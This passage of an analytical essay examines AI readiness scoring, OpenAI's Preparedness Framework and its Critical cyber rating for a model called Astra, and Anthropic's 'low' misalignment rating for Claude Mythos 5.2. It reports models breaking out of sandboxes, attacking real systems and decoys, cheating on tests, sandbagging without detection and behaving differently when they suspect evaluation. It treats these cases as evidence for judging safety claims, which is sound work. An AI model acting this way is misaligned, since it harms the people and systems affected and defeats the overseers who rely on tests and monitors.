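| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% |

With the full setup, the weak model failed on more than half of its turns and the mid model on about one in 185. The traps are meant to provoke failures, so neither rate predicts how often an agent would fail with ordinary users. But the two models received equal scores despite a large difference in their failure rates, almost a hundredfold.

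Bousetouane calls the healthcare agent the clearest sign that good context and governance can't fully make up for a model that isn't capable enough, and argues that readers need to see the four marks as well as the total. Anyone who saw the 52.04 beside the 80.00 would see where the agent is weak. But people may use the total without the marks, for instance in a procurement form that asks for a score above 75.

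The two agents tie exactly partly because 52.04 is the only mark in the table that isn't a whole number. If it were rounded to 52, the failing agent would score 79.99, just below the passing one. The context marks are a larger source of doubt. All three finance agents with the full setup should have had much the same written context, but their marks for it were 78, 72 and 87. If the mid model's setup had received the weak model's 78, its index would have been 81.6. Even then, a reader could hardly tell from a 1.6-point lead that one of these agents fails on half of its turns.

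### Checking the index's AUC

Bousetouane uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the index predicts the exam. Here, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one failing and one passing configuration in which the failing one has the lower score, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and random scores would average 0.5.

Eight configurations failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs of one failing and one passing configuration. The index ranks 31 of them correctly and ties one, so its AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98, as Bousetouane reports. Bousetouane also compares the index with simpler predictors to show that the extra marks and the cap improve the result, but most of the figures for those predictors don't match the published marks.

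| Predictor | Reported AUC | AUC recalculated from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of Evaluation and Context | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary mean of all four marks | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The largest discrepancy is for behavior alone. Every failing configuration had an Evaluation mark of 52.04 or less, and every passing one had at least 96, so this mark alone puts all 32 pairs in the right order. Adding the other three marks couldn't improve the prediction, and made it slightly worse. Bousetouane may have calculated the reported figures from other data, but the table doesn't support his conclusion that the full index predicts better than behavior does.

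The average of the three other marks ranks 27 of the 32 pairs correctly by itself, an AUC of 0.84. Almost all of this accuracy comes from separating the basic setup from the full one, since every configuration with the basic setup failed. Among the six agents with the full setup, the average ranks only three of eight pairs correctly, because the failing healthcare agent has the highest average. The behavior mark ranks all eight correctly. Six agents are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but buyers most need help in this situation, when every agent on offer has complete paperwork.

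The test was also easy. No configuration had a behavior mark between 52.04 and 96, so any cutoff in that range would have separated the failures from the passes. A harder test would include agents with marks in the 70s and 80s, where a release decision could reasonably go either way.

### A block that never changed a score

All six configurations with the basic setup triggered a block. The highest scored 56.78 before the cap, well below 64, so the cap changed nothing. The reported improvement from 0.97 to 0.98 when the cap is added therefore can't come from the scores in the table.

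The mean didn't catch two of the failures, the weak models with the full setup, and no block fired for either. The veto blocked only agents that the mean had already caught, so it made no difference in this test. Its conditions evidently allowed an agent to behave badly on about half of its turns as long as nothing in the 25 assessed turns counted as release-blocking.

A minimum behavior mark would have solved this. If any Evaluation mark below 60 triggered the cap, both agents would drop to 64, and the index would put all 32 pairs in the right order. Based on his larger run, Bousetouane similarly suggests that high-risk releases might require a minimum level of model capability. A minimum for behavior is more direct, because a capable model with a poor setup also failed about half the time. But the figure of 60 comes from looking at the results, so it would need testing on other agents before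 anyone relied on it.

### Better instructions and worse behavior

The Context mark belongs in the index more than most documentary evidence does, because an agent's written setup directly affects its behavior. The full setup cut the mid model's defect rate from about 50 percent to 0.54 percent. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) studied the effect separately in 300 conversations of 25 turns, using agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had a poor setup, a structured one, or a hardened one with extra rules on refusing, escalating and asking for confirmation.

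| Setup | Context score | Behavior score | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

The structured setup did much better on every measure. The hardened setup scored even higher as a document, but its agents behaved slightly worse. Bousetouane suggests that the added rules made the agents more cautious and less likely to complete their tasks. That may explain the lower total, but the safety score also fell, from 4.95 to 4.80, and critical failures rose. The changes are small enough that some could be due to chance.

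The change would raise the index slightly. On a scale of 100, behavior falls from 54.9 to 51.6, but context rises from 80.8 to 86.8. With compliance and governance both held at 80, the index goes up from 73.0 to 73.2. The extra rules would probably also raise the compliance mark, which would raise the index further.

In the context study, Bousetouane kept the context score out of the behavior score and the release decision so that he could test whether one predicted the other without counting the same thing twice. He described the context grade as a tool for diagnosis, "not certification", and wrote that a strong context does not prove an agent safe to deploy. In the index, the same kind of mark makes up a quarter of the readiness score. When a good setup improves the agent's behavior, the index counts the benefit twice, in the Evaluation mark and again in the Context mark. If the setup doesn't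 help, as with the weak healthcare model, the Context mark still raises the score even though the agent behaves no better.

Context scores predicted behavior to some extent. The correlation was 0.63 between the quality of an agent's reference material and its resistance to making things up, and 0.44 between its guardrails and its safety. A context score is therefore useful before testing as an easy way to find faults in the setup. It adds less once the behavioral results are available.

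### How much depends on the AI jurors

The behavior marks in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 5.5 out of 10 with a structured setup, while agents built on much weaker Llama models got 96 to 99 out of 100 with the full setup in the index's test. The studies used different domains, traps and jurors. The context study used leading models as jurors, while the index's test deliberately used a small model that a company could run on its own computers, with a larger one as a fallback.

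A small juror may miss errors that a stronger one would catch, although the two studies can't show whether this happened. The exam would not have exposed the problem, because the same scoring system judged both the exam and the turns used to compute the index. If that system consistently missed some kind of failure, the marks and the outcomes would agree but both be wrong. Having people grade a sample of the exam transcripts would be a useful check.

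With the basic setup in finance, governance rose from 50 to 61 to 63 as the model got stronger, and healthcare had the same pattern. But a better model doesn't make an organization better able to monitor or audit it. The jurors may have let the quality of the agent's answers influence how they marked the organization on the other three items, in which case the four marks are less independent than they look.

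Scores can also vary between runs. ProofAgent tells users to expect a difference of about half a point out of 10 when Anthropic models do the judging, which equals five points on the index's scale. A change of that size in the failing healthcare agent's behavior mark would put its index anywhere from 78.0 to 81.9. The index's test used different models as jurors, so their scores may vary more or less than this, but publishing the index to two decimals suggests more precision than the method is likely to have.

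### What the exam could not measure

The comparison with behavior alone is somewhat unfair to the index, because the exam is also a behavioral test, run on the same agent with the same software and similar traps. Behavior in one set of conversations should predict behavior in another, and there is little reason to expect governance evidence to improve that prediction.

The case for governance evidence is that governance may help after release. An organization that logs its agent's actions and has someone with authority to stop it may limit the damage from a failure that no test anticipated. It may also notice when an update makes the agent worse. These benefits couldn't affect ten exam turns that took place before release, so the AUC can't show either that governance is worthless or that it deserves a quarter of the score. Measuring its value would require outcome evidence. Researchers could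 follow agents with similar behavior marks after release and compare how quickly organizations with high and low governance marks detected and contained failures.

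## OpenAI's risk scorecard: the worst category decides

The ProofAgent Index averages its marks and then applies a cap. OpenAI, which got a C in the AI Safety Index under a plain average, used a stricter rule for its own models from December 2023. The most dangerous category on its scorecard set a model's overall level. A well-written policy could not raise that level, because the levels described what the model could do. OpenAI dropped the scorecard in April 2025 but kept the principle that one category can hold up a release.

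### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human direction.

Each category had four levels. In the category that includes biology, a Low model was no more useful to a weapon maker than a textbook or search engine, and a Medium model gave experts meaningful help creating a known threat. A High model could give someone with basic training enough help to create a threat, or let an expert develop a new one. A model that could help anyone create a known threat was Critical. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

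Testers were to rate each category twice. They would first test the model without safeguards, using versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find the worst case. They would then run the same tests with the safeguards on. The two ratings had different consequences:

| Rating in any category | Consequence |
|---|---|
| High or Critical before safeguards | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model |
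| High after safeguards | No release |
| Critical after safeguards | No release, and no further development except to improve safety |

Any one category can trigger these rules, so they amount to a veto. The framework doesn't define an overall risk level. Its closest statement is that OpenAI's commitments apply "when any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity", even if the others stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states explicitly that the overall risk is "determined by the highest risk across all categories", and attributes this rule to the framework.

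### Three Lows and a Medium

GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations. OpenAI rated its risk before safeguards as Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline Medium for persuasion, so its overall level was Medium. That level already made it eligible for release, so the rating after safeguards could hardly have changed the decision.

The persuasion rating also reflected the worst result within its category. The model's voice rated Low because its audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human ones on listeners' opinions, and its conversations 65 percent. Its text "marginally" reached Medium. OpenAI compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Averaging text and voice, or the twelve comparisons, might well have produced a Low.

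The same is true of the overall rating. If Low counts as 1, Medium as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4, GPT-4o's four ratings average 1.25, which is closest to Low. OpenAI could have released the model whether it used the average or the worst rating. The choice of rule matters more for the invented models in the other rows of this table. The table assumes that the ratings still apply after safeguards.

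| Four ratings | Mean | Level by mean | Level by worst category | Release under the 2023 rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Low, Low, Low (GPT-4o) | 1.25 | Low | Medium | Yes |
| Medium in all four | 2.00 | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| High, Low, Low, Low | 1.50 | Low or Medium | High | No |
| Critical, Low, Low, Low | 1.75 | Medium | Critical | No, and development stops |

If OpenAI averaged the category scores, it could release a model able to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, as long as the model scored Low in the other three categories. That model would also have a lower average risk score than one rated Medium in all four.

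Scoring the levels from 1 to 4 treats the steps between them as equal, which is doubtful when Critical could mean millions of deaths. If each level counted ten times as much as the one below, with Low at 1 and Critical at 1,000, a Critical and three Lows would average about 251, well above the 100 for High. With a large enough ratio between levels, averaging gives much the same result as using the worst category, but the builder has to choose that ratio.

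The worst-category rule has drawbacks too. It gives GPT-4o the same level as a model with four Mediums, so it is a poor way to compare models. It also produces more false alarms as categories are added. If each of four Low ratings had an independent 10 percent chance of coming out too high, the overall level would be too high 34 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for a decision about catastrophic risk.

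The rule applies only to the categories on the list. GPT-4o's overall level would have been Low without the persuasion category, which OpenAI removed in the next version of the framework.

### What the April 2025 revision kept

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

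OpenAI removed the Low and Medium thresholds, leaving only High and Critical, because the lower two played no part in its decisions. That is fair for deciding whether to release a model, since both levels allowed release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the lower levels helped people think about how models differed. Someone following a model's progress toward High would now have to work from the individual test results.

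OpenAI has dropped both the overall rating and the second rating. It called its earlier method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and now assesses each safeguard separately. It has good reason to, because a model that refuses test questions might still answer them after a clever attack. But the old rule named a level that the safeguarded model had to reach, whereas the new one requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

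Two internal reports support that judgment:

- **Capabilities Report.** This contains the results of automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold, along with anything that affects how to read them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies.
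- **Safeguards Report.** This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, the remaining risk and any limits of the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate.

The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. This chain of command is much the same as in 2023, but the commitment to outside checks is weaker. OpenAI originally promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard's evaluations. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

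*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that this leaves the chief executive free to decide whether the evaluations happen. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, makes the narrower complaint that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, so in his view it isn't much of a commitment.

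OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Version 2 drops the scorecard but in effect keeps the worst-category rule. Each category can still block a release on its own, so strong results in cybersecurity can't make up for inadequate safeguards in biology. However, outsiders no longer see a stated risk level for the model after safeguards.

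### The first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under Version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

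OpenAI halted only part of its training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. The two-week pause followed the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so the possible Critical rating was not the only reason for the slowdown.

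OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. The model attacked a hardened browser by finding unknown flaws and combining them to run commands on the host computer. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

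Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have needed to show that safeguards brought Astra down two levels, from Critical to Medium. In 2026 it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That may be correct, since Astra has other protections behind its refusals, including classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But version 2 also commits OpenAI to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and *Path to Astra* reports the 91.5 percent without giving a threshold. Readers can see that Astra improved on Sol but not how much improvement OpenAI required.

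OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, lists Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and gives no overall rating. Astra's biological and chemical level stayed at High, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. The old rule would have made the model Critical overall.

The framework may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rewrite, although OpenAI itself said it "will evolve" the document to cover training as well as release. It is also unclear who will do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

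### When the level itself is wrong

Taking the worst category's score stops a Low in one category from hiding a High in another, but it can't correct a score that is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o's true biology level had been High and the testers had recorded it as Low. The scorecard would still have shown Medium, because of persuasion, and OpenAI could still have released the model. There is no sign that this happened.

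So how testers turn test results into a risk level matters a great deal. The GPT-4o card explains this much better for persuasion than for biology.

| | Persuasion | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Effect of AI articles, chatbots and audio on people's opinions | Experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat, with or without the model's help |
| Comparison | Human-written articles, human audio and human conversation | People using only the internet |
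| Result in the text | No more persuasive overall, but better in 3 of 12 text comparisons | 69 percent on a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge |
| What would have meant a higher level | Thresholds registered in advance, values not given | Not stated |
| Level | Medium | Low |

A 69 percent score on questions about practical laboratory knowledge may still be consistent with a Low risk rating if experts score 95 percent or if the questions have little to do with building a weapon. OpenAI gives no human score for that test, and it explains the rating only by saying that the model did not advance such capabilities enough to reach Medium.

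Stein-Perlman made this criticism of the industry in June 2025, arguing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why results that looked strong, particularly in biology, meant that a model was safe. One of his examples was OpenAI's o3, released that April. It had matched or beaten human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI rated it below High, describing its models as "on the cusp" of that threshold. He said OpenAI had not explained what kept the model below the threshold, or what result would have put it over.

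In OpenAI's defense, test scores under version 2 only inform a "holistic judgment", and a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. OpenAI also reserves the right to redact results to protect safety or intellectual property, and a detailed account of which steps a model can't yet help with could be useful to people who want to make a weapon. But OpenAI promised in the same document to publish its reasoning for release decisions, and a threshold score, or the score of a human expert, would reveal little about how to make one.

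In July 2025, three months after releasing o3, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This shows how much the rating depends on whether OpenAI requires evidence that a model has High capability or evidence that it doesn't. If OpenAI had also needed to rule out High capability in April, o3 might have received the higher rating on the same test results. The o3 rating may still have been right, since the agent was more capable and OpenAI had predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold.

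A reporting standard called STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, addresses the gap in explanation. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should report what each test measures, how they ran it, how humans performed, and how the results led to their conclusion about risk. GPT-4o's biology entry, which is a year older than the standard, covers the first two fairly well and the last badly. Following STREAM doesn't show that a risk level is right, and a company could report a weak test in full. But an expert who disagreed with the level would have something specific to dispute.

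Underestimating a model can also leave it without safeguards. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the monitoring OpenAI now requires was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki's account is about the company's expectations, not a formal rating, but a rating that is too low would have the same effect because the framework ties safeguards to levels.

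Better tests would help, and OpenAI already treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because users may find ways to get more out of a model after release. Sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose, is a harder problem. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Version 2's remedy is to find a test method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, but OpenAI would first have to suspect that the model was holding back.

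## Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

If a model holds back during tests, its risk level can be too low whatever rule combines the categories. Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A misaligned model acts on aims or reasoning that its developers would reject. Anthropic has published a lot of behavioral evidence for the rating, but much of it comes from a model that often suspects it is being tested.

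### The argument for "low"

Most of the case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That report covers models up to July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and the Mythos 5.2 system card treats alignment risk as a change from that baseline. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, severe misalignment it has missed that affects many situations, and severe misalignment it has missed that appears only in particular ones. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company then breaks each kind into three factors:

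Risk = Σ (chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented)

Anthropic fills in the formula with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", not numbers. It bases those phrases on every kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What Anthropic relies on |
|---|---|
| Documentary | A list of eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe |
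| Implementation | Monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), code review, protection of model weights, a review before internal deployment |
| Behavioral | Sandbox tests, automated audits of conduct, honesty tests, tests of whether the model can act covertly, outside testing |
| Outcome | Pilot use inside the company, and incidents |

The rating depends partly on judgment. For example, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models, given its experience with earlier Claude models, and that its eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Mowshowitz rejects the second claim because ruling out the pathways a company thought of provides little evidence about any it missed.

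The formula also has a weakness, because safeguards can fail together. If tests and monitoring each miss a dangerous tendency one time in ten, and they fail independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the same ability to hide defeats both, they both miss it closer to one time in ten. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if its models had strong covert capabilities. It concluded that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz thinks "low" was right for the August models, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he tentatively agrees with that rating for the new model.

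Monitoring has produced some reassuring results. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported misbehavior in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task, and no sandbagging or long-term deception. Monitoring can also catch problems that tests miss. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviors of an earlier Mythos model appeared only during monitored internal use, which a 24-hour review had allowed.

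### One word for 39 percent and 3.1 percent

In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much, but Mythos 5's rate was more than twelve times that of Mythos 5.2.

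The rating doesn't reflect that drop. Mythos 5 was the main released model behind the August "low" rating, and Mythos 5.2 has the same rating. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's risk even lower when it came out. The summary of the model's system card first described its alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card.

There are good reasons for this. The rating measures catastrophic risk, and using a stray credential isn't a catastrophe. A more capable model could also do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, which would offset some of the improvement. But a reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that alignment had got worse since June, even though it had got much better on this test. Risk can also change without changing the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 put the model's alignment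 risk at "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Mythos 5's poor result fits its behavior elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent). The two tests are too different for one rate to predict the other, but both are evidence that the model oversteps its limits.

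### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2's better result is harder to interpret. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In Anthropic's own measure, an investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. AISI's figure is higher, probably in part because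 a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does.

Awareness matters because a test result is a mixture of two rates. If a is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, then:

Rate in tests = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not suspicious)

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, and all of the 3.1 percent in the sandbox tests comes from the remaining cases. If the model were suspicious in 43 percent of cases, it would then misbehave in about 5 percent of the cases in which it suspected nothing. If it were suspicious in 96 percent, it would misbehave in 78 percent of the rest. Neither figure is an estimate, since the three percentages come from different tests and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. At the other extreme, if suspicion has no effect, the rate is 3.1 percent however often the model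 is suspicious. Working out how often a model misbehaves when it suspects nothing therefore requires measuring how suspicion changes its behavior, as well as how often it is suspicious.

That is cheema's criticism of the system card, which gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. One outside test suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured their behavior. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too.

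The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, though it had almost never cheated in most of the environments built to catch cheating. A developer who looked only at those environments could easily have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Anthropic says that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. In the August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes, but argued that awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz objects that awareness undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This is a strong objection, because a dangerous model has more reason than a harmless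 one to behave differently when watched, so the tests are least reliable when the model is dangerous.

### What behavioral testing can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu make a more general version of this argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). They argue that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so no amount of good behavior can prove the property absent. They call a safety claim "fragile" (though it may still be true) if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

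They accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias and robustness, but not to show that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. By that standard, Anthropic's 3.1 percent is a sound measure of behavior in one kind of sandbox. Test results alone would be weak support for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, which is presumably why Anthropic adds monitoring, interpretability and experience with past models.

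Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and picked seven for closer study. None of the seven consistently matched the evidence it called for with the access that independent testers have. They rated the gap widest for California's 2025 law on frontier AI because, in their reading, its claims about catastrophic risk depend on access to a model's internals that outside testers don't get. They checked the primary legal text for only four of the 21 ratings, and they acknowledge that the ratings are partly judgment.

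They want legal texts to state what behavioral tests can establish, and they want outside testers to get three further kinds of evidence:

- **Linear probes.** A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the model is being deceptive.
- **Activation patching.** Testers alter parts of the model's internal activity to find out which parts produce a behavior.
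- **Before-and-after comparisons.** Testers check whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training or was there already.

An independent body would set minimum results in advance, such as an AUC of 0.95 for a probe. The tester would rerun the developer's analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if it fell short of the minimum. The cited probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten out of every eleven flags would be false alarms.

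The proposal has bigger problems. According to the proposal itself, current secure environments can handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters but not full analysis of the largest ones. A probe can also give reproducible results without identifying the real cause of a behavior, and a developer could train a model to score well on the probe. The pilot would be useful practice, but it covers only claims that testers can check on a set of examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. Testers can't establish the absence of hidden objectives this way.

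### A failed test is still strong evidence

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that their argument applies much more to passed tests than to failed ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Suppose also that a model with the tendency hides it well and fails only 20 percent of tests, while a model without it fails 1 percent by accident. By Bayes' rule, one failed test raises the chance from 10 to 69 percent, while one passed test lowers it only to 8 percent.

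Now suppose the model can't recognize the test and would fail it 90 percent of the time if it had the tendency. A pass then lowers the chance that it has the tendency from 10 to about 1 percent. Passed tests are therefore much stronger evidence when testers can keep the model from recognizing them or can correct for the effect of recognition. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues for giving outside evaluators access to models' internals partly for this reason. Running more tests of the same kind helps less, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

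A weighted mean can't represent this asymmetry because it treats a ten-point rise in a test score and a ten-point fall as equally informative. A rating that stays at "low" through both changes can't represent it either.

Failed tests also need interpretation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, so awareness of a test can make behavior look worse as well as better. These failures are still worth acting on because the systems were real.

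### METR's review of the August report

To check a rating, outsiders need the argument behind it. METR checked the argument behind another "low" rating in the August report, which concerned AI's effect on the pace of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for that risk in Anthropic's policy as two conditions: the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

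In the public version of its report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

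In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have described the acceleration more informatively than "less than two". Anthropic's wording may have been literally true, but the problem was that readers got a firmer answer than the company had in private. METR's own estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's benchmark-based figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, falling to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

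A score would probably have missed this. Anthropic had defined a threshold, measured itself against it and published the result, so it would have received full marks on a checklist, and 1.97 is a pass if the limit is 2. METR could check whether the private evidence supported the public wording. It had done a similar check on the February report, which rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

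Whether the threshold had been crossed remained in dispute. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed, and Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic declined to apply it to Mythos 5.2. On November 10, the day after Mythos 5.2 was released, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

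Preparing for a review can also expose problems. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Later, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident was in those. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

### How much the reviewers saw

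METR published four pieces of work on Anthropic between October 20 and November 9, and its access varied widely among them. The longest investigation is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which METR carried out alongside its review of the research section. METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before release (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the misalignment section a lighter review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

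| Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Private report, internal data, about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information |
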